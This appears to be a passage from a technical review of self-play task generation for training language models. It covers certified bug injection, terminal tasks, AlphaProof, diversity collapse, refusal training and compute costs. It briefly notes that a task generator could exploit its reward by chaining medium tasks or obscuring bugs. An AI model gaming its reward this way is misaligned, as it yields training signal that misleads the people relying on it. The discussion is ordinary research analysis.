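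Problems that are too hard for the solver can also be used as models for new ones, as GASP does with real competition problems. *MagicBeanStalk* (2026) argues that a hard problem with a verified solution specifies the reasoning that the solver lacks. A strong teacher model uses both to write new problems that need the same reasoning. The solver is meant to get these new problems right some of the time, and it trains on them instead of the hard problem.

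### Starting from the solution

The abduction tasks in *Absolute Zero*, which give the solver a program and an output and ask for an input, are a simple case of construction. Suppose a program squares a whole number and returns the remainder after division by 1,009, and the generator picks 123 as the input. The interpreter computes $123^2 = 15{,}129$ and returns 1,003. The solver then has to find a number below 1,009 whose square leaves the same remainder. Only 123 and 886 work, and a solver without a shortcut may have to try hundreds of numbers.

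The generator can make the task harder with little extra work. If it replaces 1,009 with the product of two very large primes, the puzzle becomes as hard as the earlier factoring example, and any large number could serve as the certificate instead of 123. The strong form of the objection is therefore false for certificates made by construction.

### Bugs made by breaking working software

Wei and colleagues apply construction to real software. Their bug-injecting agent explores a repository, works out how to run the tests, and submits five things: a patch that adds a bug, a script that runs the tests, a list of the test files, a parser for the test output, and a second patch that weakens the tests so they no longer catch the bug. The solver gets the broken code and the reverse of the weakening patch, which shows the tests the repair must pass. The system deletes the version history first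 so the solver can't look up the original code.

Before the solver sees a bug, a program checks that:

- the test files exist in the original repository and include every file that the weakening patch changes
- the parser reliably turns the test output into a list of passes and failures
- enough tests pass on the original code
- the bug changes at least a minimum number of files
- enough of the tests that used to pass now fail
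- weakening the tests makes some of these failures disappear
- restoring any one of the changed files makes at least one failing test pass.

The certificate comes from the tests passing on the original code, and the other rules mostly concern the quality of the bug. The last rule is meant to exclude changes unrelated to the failure, but it also excludes some hard bugs. If every failing test depends on two broken files, restoring either file alone makes none of them pass, and the program rejects the bug. Coordinating changes in two places is often harder than making two separate repairs, so a rule about quality can limit difficulty even when the certificate doesn't.

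Some of these harder bugs may return as part of new tasks. When the solver fails to repair a bug, the system can add the failed repair to the broken code and use the result as a new task, which Wei and colleagues call a higher-order bug. The original code still solves this task, so the certificate still applies. Wei and colleagues stop at the second order because further rounds would be more likely to repeat existing bugs.

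Self-play raised a 32-billion-parameter coding model's score by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 points on SWE-bench Pro. Throughout training, the self-play model scored higher than a comparison model that trained in the same software environments with human-written or human-curated issue descriptions and tests. Both benchmarks contain the flawed tasks described earlier, but those flaws should affect the two models about equally. Wei and colleagues estimate the noise in a comparison on SWE-bench Verified at around 2 points.

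However, constructing a task to be solvable doesn't guarantee that it's difficult. When the instructions only asked for bugs, the agent tended to make trivial one-line changes, such as setting a variable to 1 instead of 0, and the solver learned the least. Asking the agent to remove substantial pieces of code worked better, and mixing removals with reversals of past changes from the version history worked best. A solver trained only on valid, solvable bugs saved from earlier self-play did worse than one that kept generating new ones.

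Construction lets the generator make bugs beyond the solver's current ability, but the reward partly discourages them, because a valid bug that the solver never fixes earns almost as little as an invalid one. In one experiment, Wei and colleagues instead gave a reward of 1 for any valid bug and −1 for any invalid one, whatever the solve rate. The solver did almost as well as with the original reward. The researchers suggest that the generator learns little from a single noisy number about what makes a bug hard, and that bugs that are too hard make training less efficient but don't otherwise harm it.

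### When the way back is missing

*CLI-Gym* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) creates tasks by damaging the environment that software runs in, rather than the software itself. An agent starts with an environment in which all the tests pass and runs commands that damage it, for example by overwriting part of a shared library. If at least one test then fails, a language model uses the error messages to write a description of the problem. The method produced 1,655 tasks from 29 repositories.

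The certificate here is weaker than it is for code. A solver can always undo a change to source code by retyping the original text. The undamaged environment proves that a passing state exists, but not that the solver can get back to it. If the agent has destroyed a library file, the solver has to rebuild it or find another copy, which may be impossible without an internet connection. The reverse game had the same difficulty with irreversible moves.

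Strong models produced 417 successful attempts at these 1,655 tasks, so at most 417 tasks had a recorded success. A search filter using those attempts would have discarded at least 1,238 tasks, about three quarters of the pool. Some of the unsolved tasks may be valuable and some may be impossible. Lin and colleagues trained their models only on successful attempts, 291 of them, so their training was still limited to what the strong models could do. It raised a 235-billion-parameter model's score on an earlier version of Terminal-Bench by 21.1 points, to 46.1%. But construction raises the limit on difficulty only if the training method can also use tasks that nobody has solved yet.

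### Making the solution longer

A generator can also make a task harder by extending its solution. *Recursive Synthesis for Long-Horizon Terminal Tasks* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) starts with 639 working terminal tasks and rewrites them over 15 rounds. In each round, the generator adds steps to the reference solution, changes the environment to support them, and then updates the checker and the instruction to match. The reference solution must pass the new checker in a fresh environment, and everything the checker tests must be stated in the instruction or discoverable in the workspace. The generator can then extend accepted tasks again.

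Over the rounds, the median reference solution grew from 67 to 374 lines, and the median number of commands from 40 to 244. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the model that wrote the tasks, solved 90% of the first-round tasks within four attempts but only 2.5% of those from round 15. By round 15, then, the model was producing certified tasks that it could rarely solve itself, contrary to the strong objection.

Much of this difficulty may just be length. On a scoring rule that counted nearly complete work as a pass, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pass rate fell from 72% on the starting tasks to 4% in the last round, and GPT-5.6 Sol's fell from 72.2% to 7%. If every command carries the same independent risk of failure, a task with 6.1 times as many commands should have a pass rate of about

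$$0.72^{6.1} \approx 0.13.$$

Length alone would therefore take the pass rate from 72% to about 13%. The remaining drop could mean that the later steps are harder, that mistakes become harder to recover from, or that more of the late tasks are ill-posed. GPT-5.6 Sol completed some late tasks, in more than 100 steps, so they can't all be ill-posed.

After training with reinforcement learning on the generated tasks, Qwen3.5-27B gained 8.2 points on Terminal-Bench 2 and 4.0 on a benchmark of longer tasks. Li and colleagues say they observed no ceiling after 15 rounds. That seems right for the difficulty of the tasks, but the benchmark gains don't show whether the hardest tasks were the useful ones.

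### Difficulty that has to be discovered

The methods so far can make a task hard in three main ways: by choosing a process that is easier to run forward than backward, by hiding a fault in more code, or by requiring more steps. Each can increase difficulty almost indefinitely, but the solver may learn little from the resulting tasks. Wei and colleagues point out that a generator could hide one type of bug under increasingly obscure code, or chain together tasks of medium difficulty until the solver fails often enough to maximize the generator's reward.

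Construction helps much less when the hard part is finding something that nobody has. A generator can certify the task of making a program run ten times faster only if it already has the faster program. It can't construct a certified task from an open question in mathematics, because it would have to start from the missing proof. A generator that breaks software can only create tasks that restore behaviour the software already had. The solver might find a better repair than the original code, but the tests don't require one.

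Practice on constructed tasks might still help with discovery, though a certificate gives no evidence that skills transfer that far. For instance, recovering a large piece of missing code requires a solver to understand how the rest of the program works, and that skill might carry over.

### Prove it or disprove it

In formal mathematics, a designer can pose a task without having a solution in advance by accepting either a proof or a disproof. AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system described in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025), learns by trying to prove or disprove statements in Lean. A false statement would be an impossible task if the system had to prove it, but the system can instead try to disprove it by proving its negation, and a proof of the negation is as good for training as any other proof.

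This let the team use unchecked statements. A language model translated about 1 million problems from ordinary language into about 80 million Lean statements. Many were presumably wrong, since the final translation system got 60% of 50 representative olympiad problems right on its first try. But a mistranslation is still a definite mathematical statement, and Hubert and colleagues report that the proving system often proved or disproved the incorrect ones quickly.

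For each attempt, a program picks a statement, chooses at random whether AlphaProof should prove or disprove it, and sets a limit on the search. It prioritizes statements that are new, that have had few attempts, or that AlphaProof solves only some of the time. A statement that AlphaProof repeatedly fails to prove or disprove drops in priority but stays in the pool, and its search limit grows with each recent failure up to a maximum. The program never retries a statement that AlphaProof has disproved.

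Unlike the o3 filter, this method can retry an unsolved statement when the system is stronger. The network learns only from successful proofs and disproofs, so a statement that can't be solved wastes computation but doesn't directly affect what the network learns. Choosing at random whether to prove or disprove a statement also wastes computation, because about half the attempts at a true statement go into trying to disprove it. A few statements may have neither a proof nor a disproof, because the axioms don't settle them.

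At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems, including one that only five human contestants solved. For each of the three, it first spent two to three days training on variants of the problem. Hubert and colleagues generated hundreds of thousands of variants per problem and checked only that they were valid Lean, leaving the system to prove or disprove them. On a set of 258 past olympiad problems, AlphaProof solved 58.3% with such training and 43.7% with a long search alone, though the training used about 1,000 times as much computation per problem.

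These results are strong evidence that a system can reach a high level without a certificate for each training task. They don't show that certificates would have held it back, because the paper includes no comparison with a version trained only on statements with known proofs.

The method also requires a program that can verify that a task has no solution. For a maze, an exhaustive search can prove that there is no route to the goal. For a bug, the program would have to prove that no possible patch passes the tests, and running the tests on any number of patches can't establish that. For most of the terminal and software tasks described above, there is no practical way to prove that no solution exists.

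### How difficulty changed during training

Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, measured how the difficulty of certified tasks changed in *Absolute Zero*. They collected 800 output-prediction questions from different stages of training and had both the self-play model and the original 7-billion-parameter model answer each one eight times. Questions from later stages had lower solve rates and drew longer answers, especially from the self-play model. Both models were fixed during the test, so the change must have come from the questions. The questions had become harder even though an interpreter had to compute every answer in advance.

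Difficulty alone didn't determine how much the solver learned, though. When Chae and colleagues changed the generator's reward to favour questions the solver passes half the time, final accuracy on their validation questions fell by 2%. They also found that self-play models did better than the original models on coding and mathematics tests when each model had only a few attempts per problem. With many attempts, the original models did slightly better, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Self-play seems to have made the models more reliable at problems they could already solve occasionally.

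They argue that this limit is built into the training method. In simplified form, each update changes the probability of an answer $y$ to a task $x$ as follows:

$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_t(y \mid x)\, w_t(y, x)}{Z_t(x)},$$

where $w_t$ is larger for answers that score well and $Z_t$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. An answer that starts with probability zero stays at zero. If the original model gives every correct answer zero probability, the solver will never succeed, whatever tasks the generator sets.

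In practice, a language model gives almost every answer some tiny probability, so the exact result rarely applies. Chae and colleagues therefore add a second version. Let $S$ be the set of answers to which the original model gives a probability below some small threshold. The total probability of this set can grow by at most a factor $C$ in each update:

$$\pi_{t+1}(S \mid x) \le C\,\pi_t(S \mid x).$$

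They conclude that the total stays negligible, but the formula doesn't guarantee this when $C$ is even slightly above 1. With $C = 1.05$, it allows growth by a factor of about 17,000 over 200 updates, enough to turn a one-in-a-million chance into nearly 2%. The bound explains why the solver is unlikely to find rare answers quickly, but it doesn't rule out learning them eventually.

*What Outcome RL Buys*, which compares trained models with their originals, also suggests that a model can get past its original abilities through training, but that this is uncommon. After the extra attempts, trained models again solved 162 problems that their originals still failed, and the reverse was true for 70. The net gain was 92 problems across 19 pairs of models, or about five per pair. A solver can therefore fail to get past its original abilities even when there is no limit on how hard its tasks can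 get.

One way around the limit, as Chae and colleagues note, is to train the solver on answers it didn't produce, and certificates can supply these. When OpenAI's robot arm imitated Alice's actions after failing to reach a goal, it learned from movements it might never have tried. The certificate for a task built backward may be less instructive. In the remainder puzzle, 123 is a correct answer, but it doesn't show the solver how to find the next answer.

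## What the requirement costs in variety and computation

A designer who requires certificates loses some kinds of task altogether and spends computing time on proposals that never reach the solver. The variety of the training pool can shrink in three ways:

- The format excludes tasks that no program can check, such as writing an essay.
- The generator settles on a few templates that reliably pass the gate.
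- The pool contains no impossible tasks, so the solver never practises recognizing one.

Most of the evidence on templates comes from systems without certificates. It suggests that generators narrow their output whether or not anyone checks that the tasks can be solved.

### Tasks that no program can check

A task can have many valid outcomes and still have a certificate, as the abduction puzzles in *Absolute Zero* do. But a certificate requires a program that can tell good outcomes from bad ones, and nobody has such a program for a short story or a tactful email. *SCOPE* handles open-ended work by using a judge, so it has no certificate. The requirement also excludes some programming tasks. *Absolute Zero* forbids Python's random-number modules, so it can't generate a task about predicting the result of simulated dice rolls.

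*R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) provides some indirect evidence on how much this matters. It compares *Absolute Zero*, which trains only on Python puzzles, with *R-Zero*, which trains on uncertified mathematics questions in ordinary language. On three tests of general reasoning, an 8-billion-parameter model averages 34.4% with *Absolute Zero* and 33.4% with *R-Zero*, while a 4-billion-parameter model averages 29.3% and 29.8%. The narrower format did no visible harm, but all three tests have questions with definite answers, so they couldn't detect a loss of ability in tasks like essay writing.

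### The same problem in different words

*R-Zero* penalizes its generator for repetition by grouping the questions in each batch by shared wording and deducting more reward for questions in larger groups. Li and colleagues found that this penalty fell during training while the questions became more repetitive. The penalty covers only the current batch, so the generator can repeat questions from earlier batches without losing reward. It also compares only wording, so two versions of the same puzzle count as different if one is about the heads and legs of chickens and rabbits and the other is about cars and motorcycles.

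One measure of repetition uses a coding model to turn each question into a short Python function, with variable names like `x` in place of words like "rabbits". A second model turns the function into a vector, and the angle between two vectors shows how similar the questions are. As another check, GPT-4o compares each new question with the three most similar earlier ones. In *R-Zero*, the share of questions that GPT-4o labeled as duplicates rose from 71% to 84%.

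Those percentages need some care because GPT-4o was prompted to call two questions duplicates if they used the same core method, such as the quadratic formula, and to lean towards "duplicate" when in doubt. Some of the rise may also come from the growing number of earlier questions, which makes a close match more likely even if the generator hasn't changed.

The remedy is a penalty that covers the whole history. If $m$ is a question's similarity to the closest earlier question and $\bar m$ is its average similarity to all of them, the generator loses

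$$0.5\max(0,\, m - 0.5) + 0.5\max(0,\, \bar m - 0.25).$$

A question with $m = 0.9$ and $\bar m = 0.35$ loses 0.25, half the maximum difficulty reward in this system. The solver also practises on earlier questions, which make up 30% of its training set. With these changes, the share of duplicates fell from 59% to 53%, even though the history was growing.

The table gives average scores on seven mathematics tests.

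| Model | Method | After 3 iterations | After 5 iterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | *R-Zero* | 49.1 | 42.9 |
| 4B | *R-Diverse* | 50.7 | 52.6 |
| 8B | *R-Zero* | 54.7 | 53.1 |
| 8B | *R-Diverse* | 55.4 | 56.5 |

The gaps after three iterations are small compared with the noise. The smaller *R-Diverse* model's score on one test, AIME 2025, rose from 2.2% to 16.0% between the second and fourth iterations, enough to move the seven-test average by two points. The ten-point gap at the end of the 4B runs is much harder to explain by chance.

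Certificates can't have caused this narrowing, because *R-Zero* takes its answers from majority votes and the Python functions in *R-Diverse* only measure similarity. The difficulty reward is an obvious possible cause, but none of the ablations removes it.

### Blocking a quarter of the vocabulary

*Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (Dineen, RRV and colleagues, 2026) also starts from *R-Zero*, but restricts the words the generator can use. For each batch of questions, it blocks a random 15% or 25% of the vocabulary, apart from what the format needs. A generator that often writes about farmers may be unable to use "farmer", and because the blocked words change with each batch, it can't keep using the same substitute.

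The study measures variety at three levels. The simplest measure is overlap in wording. The Vendi score uses vectors that represent meaning to estimate how many distinct types of question there are, and epiplexity estimates how much learnable structure the questions contain. In ordinary *R-Zero*, nearly all the collapse in variety happened between the first and second iterations, but overlap in wording stayed flat and so did not reveal it. With a quarter of the vocabulary blocked, the Vendi score was about 15 question types higher and epiplexity was about 35% higher.

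For the 8-billion-parameter model, blocking 25% raised the average score on six mathematics tests from 39.4% to 43.8%. The gain is about 2.6 standard errors if the errors on the six tests are independent. The 4-billion-parameter model's average rose from 38.3% to 39.3% with 15% blocked, which could be chance, and fell to 36.5% with 25% blocked.

The extra variety came with more bad questions. GPT-4.1 mini judged the questions that fell in the difficulty range used for training. For the 8B model, the share that were well-posed fell from 91% without blocking to 79% with it, and the share whose stated answer was correct fell from 32% to 23%. But blocking put far more questions in the range, so the number with correct answers doubled from 163 to 325. For the 4B model, that number hardly changed (275 and 269), which may be why the smaller model gained so little.

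In another test, Dineen and colleagues kept only the questions whose answers GPT-5 mini confirmed, and trained a new 4B model on them. The model averaged 41.3% when trained on questions from the restricted generator and 38.2% when trained on questions from the ordinary one. So variety seems to help even when another model checks the answers.

Dineen and colleagues blame the narrowing on the lack of verification. In a game like Go, the rules ensure that a hard position really is demanding, but nothing does the same for a question in ordinary language. If they are right, certificates should reduce the narrowing. However, Lean accepted proofs for both *CompassPlay*'s near-copies and the "or" theorems of Bailey and colleagues, so verification isn't enough to keep a generator's output varied.

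The difficulty reward doesn't fully explain the narrowing either. A question gets this reward only when between 30% and 70% of the solver's answers agree, and by the last iteration 6.4% of the ordinary 8B generator's questions fell in that range. A generator that had simply learned to exploit the reward should have produced more of them. All the self-play runs used this reward and none used certificates, so the experiments can't separate the two possible causes.

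### Mazes that look alike

Researchers had encountered a similar problem in mazes and other simulated environments. Li, Li and Varakantham (2023) argue in *Marginal Benefit and Diversity Induced Unsupervised Environment Design* that methods like PLR, which choose levels only by how much the solver might learn from them, may fill their buffers with nearly identical levels.

The method compares levels by what the solver sees in them. It picks a small set of observations to represent each level and measures how closely they match those from other levels. A new level replaces the most redundant level in the buffer if it is less similar to the others than that level is. Comparing the settings that produce the levels would be less reliable, because a large change in a setting can leave the level looking much the same.

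The generator's reward estimates regret by comparing the solver's return with that of a copy saved before the solver's latest update. Li, Li and Varakantham report that the solver learned faster and performed better on new levels than it did with earlier methods.

No certificate is involved here, so if the buffers did fill up with similar levels, the scoring method was probably the cause. The variety measure also ignores solvability, so a walled-off maze could enter the buffer because its unusual layout gives the solver unusual views.

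### Learning to answer "I don't know"

A solver that trains only on solvable tasks never gains anything by refusing one. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, tested how this affects language models by training four of them on competition mathematics problems. Each problem included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer. Ordinary reinforcement learning still cut refusals of unanswerable questions by more than 80% in some cases. After training, none of the models refused more than 2% of a test set of competition problems altered to have no answer.

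They then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones, which OpenAI's o3-mini made by changing real problems, for instance by deleting a key fact. The model earned a reward of 1 for refusing to answer one of these. The table gives refusal rates on a separate set of unanswerable word problems, and accuracy on AMC 2023, the answerable test where accuracy fell most.

| Model | Refusals, ordinary training | Refusals, with 10% unanswerable | AMC accuracy, ordinary | AMC accuracy, with 10% |
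|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% | 81% | 55% | 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% | 85% | 57% | 50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | 79% | 15% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% | 4% | 57% | 47% |

Shi and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy as minimal. That is fair for four of the five answerable tests, where the changes ranged from a loss of 5 points to a gain of 2, but less so for AMC. Part of the AMC drop may be noise, because the test has only 40 problems and the smallest model lost the most on it while hardly learning to refuse.

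These problems were written by people rather than generated, and the study has no gate, but a gate that admits only solvable tasks produces the same kind of pool. Removing the gate wouldn't fix this, because the solver has to be rewarded for refusing, and that requires knowing which tasks are impossible. Two of the researchers checked a sample of o3-mini's altered problems and judged 87% correct. At that rate, about 1.3% of the mixed training set was faulty, and the solver was sometimes rewarded for giving up on problems it could have solved.

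Later work supports the remedy. In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) also reward a model for identifying the missing information. Their 3-billion-parameter model got better at refusing unanswerable questions and still did well on answerable ones. *Learning the Boundary of Solvability* (2025) uses separate rewards for recognizing that a problem has no answer and for refusing a problem that the solver would probably get wrong.

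The effect of ordinary training is less settled. According to a survey, *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), reinforcement learning on its own tends to make models invent more answers, but combining it with supervised training may reduce the problem. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) shows that the penalty for wrong answers matters too. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong one costs $\lambda$ and abstaining earns 0, a model with accuracy $p$ does better by answering when

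$$p - \lambda(1-p) > 0, \quad\text{that is,}\quad p > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}.$$

A small model was initially right on 70% of the school mathematics problems it answered. When trained under a penalty that put this threshold at 75%, it passed 75% accuracy within 40 steps and kept answering. With a penalty about three times as large, it abstained even on problems it had always solved. All these problems had answers, though, so the experiment is about admitting ignorance rather than spotting impossible tasks.

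The skill matters in practice because people ask for impossible things. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) gave 17 models 270 coding requests that nobody could satisfy. The models refused 31% of the time and wrote code with no real basis 54% of the time. They wrongly refused only one of 1,547 solvable requests, so they could probably refuse more often without rejecting many solvable ones.

### What one admitted task costs

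If processing a proposal costs $C$ on average and the gate accepts a share $a$ of proposals, each admitted task costs

$$\frac{C}{a}.$$

Suppose a generator takes 10 minutes to plant a bug in some software and the tests take 2 minutes to run. If 80 of every 100 proposals pass, each certified task costs $12/0.8 = 15$ minutes. Now suppose the designers also want bugs that the solver fixes only some of the time, so they give it three 20-minute attempts at each of those 80 bugs. The average cost of a proposal becomes

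$$C = 10 + 2 + 0.8 \times 60 = 60 \text{ minutes}.$$

If only 20 of the original 100 proposals have the right difficulty, each admitted task takes $60/0.2 = 300$ minutes. In this example, admitting a task by measuring its difficulty takes 20 times as long as admitting it by certification.

Certificates aren't always so cheap. The main costs in the systems described earlier are:

| Cost | Example |
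|---|---|
| Writing a solution | Code-as-Task admitted 5.2% of its online-shop tasks, or about one in 19 |
| Running the checker | *Absolute Zero* runs each program twice, which takes very little time |
| Sampling attempts | The o3 filter made 16 attempts per terminal task and kept about half the tasks, so each cost about 32 attempts |
| Training an antagonist | PAIRED runs and trains a second agent for as long as the solver trains |

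If the o3 filter stopped at the first success, it would need fewer attempts on easy tasks, but every rejected task would still take all 16. The filter also discards many valid hard tasks, and the compute spent on them raises the average compute per accepted task. The compute PAIRED uses for its antagonist doesn't depend on $a$, because PAIRED has no gate. Using an old copy of the solver, as Li, Li and Varakantham do, avoids training a second agent, but the copy still has to attempt every level.

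Sampling can justify the compute it uses if the solver also learns from the attempts, as it does in the theorem-proving system of Bailey and colleagues. When the attempts only measure difficulty, all of that compute is overhead for producing the task.

*Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (Wolf, Watts and colleagues, 2026) reports acceptance rates for bugs planted in real software. A bug counts as usable if it passes a validity check and at least two of three solver attempts finish. In three groups of repositories, 29.8%, 15.5% and 8.9% of the generator's attempts produced a usable bug. If $C$ were 60 minutes in all three groups, a usable bug would take about 3.4, 6.5 and 11.2 hours, respectively.

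### Predicting the solve rate with PROPEL

Wolf and colleagues try to avoid most of the sampling by predicting how hard a task will be. Their method, PROPEL, works like this:

1. A generator writes a pool of tasks, and the solver attempts each one several times.
2. A frozen copy of the generator reads each task, and a program records some of its activations, the numbers that the network computes internally.
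3. A small classifier, called a probe, learns to predict from these activations whether a task has the right difficulty. For puzzles, that means the solver passes one, two or three times out of eight.
4. The generator trains with the probe's score as its reward for valid tasks and a fixed penalty for invalid ones. The solver makes no attempts during this stage.

The main comparison used *Absolute Zero*'s induction puzzles and a solver with 3 billion parameters. The untrained generator produced puzzles of the right difficulty 10.1% of the time. Training it with 53,664 real solver attempts raised this to 14.0%. PROPEL raised it to 20.0% and, by the paper's count, used 22,592 attempts, all made in advance. One possible reason the probe's predictions worked better than real attempts is that the probe gives a graded score, while the real attempts only showed whether a puzzle was in the target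 range.

The saving is probably smaller than those figures suggest. The number 22,592 is exactly eight attempts at each puzzle in the 80% of the probe's 3,530-puzzle data set that was used for training. The researchers also discarded surplus puzzles to get equal numbers of suitable and unsuitable ones, and the discarded puzzles had presumably taken eight attempts each as well. About 15% of the untrained generator's valid puzzles were suitable, so finding the 1,765 suitable ones would have taken about 93,000 attempts. But one probe can be used for many training runs, while real attempts have to be repeated for each run, so PROPEL would still need fewer attempts in total from the second run onward.

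The probe's score is a rough estimate of whether a task is suitable. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on suitable and on unsuitable tasks, was between 0.59 and 0.66 across the experiments, where guessing would give 0.5. If it classifies 65% of each group correctly and 15% of tasks are suitable, only about a quarter of the tasks it marks as suitable really are. This is enough to steer a generator, but a high score is not a certificate that any attempt would pass.

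Any proof of solvability in PROPEL comes from the program behind each puzzle or the original code behind each bug. The mathematics problems have no certificate, and Wolf and colleagues score a problem only if two other models agree on its answer in all four of their attempts.

The certificates mattered most for the software tasks, where training made the bugs much harder. In repositories that PROPEL had not trained on, the results were:

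| Solver's attempts | Untrained generator (61 bugs) | PROPEL (148 bugs) |
|---|---|---|
| All succeeded | 72% | 20% |
| Some succeeded | 10% | 20% |
| None succeeded | 18% | 61% |

The share of bugs with the right difficulty doubled, but the share the solver never fixed more than tripled. Designers can keep the unfixed bugs for a stronger solver, since the original code proves they can be fixed.

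PROPEL also narrowed the generator's output. Puzzles about sorting and order made up 74% of what it produced for the smaller solver, while the untrained generator's most common topic made up 32% of its output. Wolf and colleagues also trained versions without the validity check in the reward. The version with the check produced at least as many useful tasks, and its tasks were about as varied. Of these experiments, this comparison comes closest to separating the effects of the validity check and the difficulty signal, and it suggests that the narrowing comes from the difficulty signal rather than the check.

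One remedy, using the lower score of two probes, reduced the most common topic's share only to 69%. A more successful version trained a second probe on puzzles that the first had wrongly approved. With both probes, the most common topic's share fell to 32% and the generator still produced suitable puzzles 15.3% of the time, though that result comes from a single run. With the second probe alone, 99.7% of the puzzles were valid, but nearly all were about manipulating text and only 1.8% had the right difficulty.
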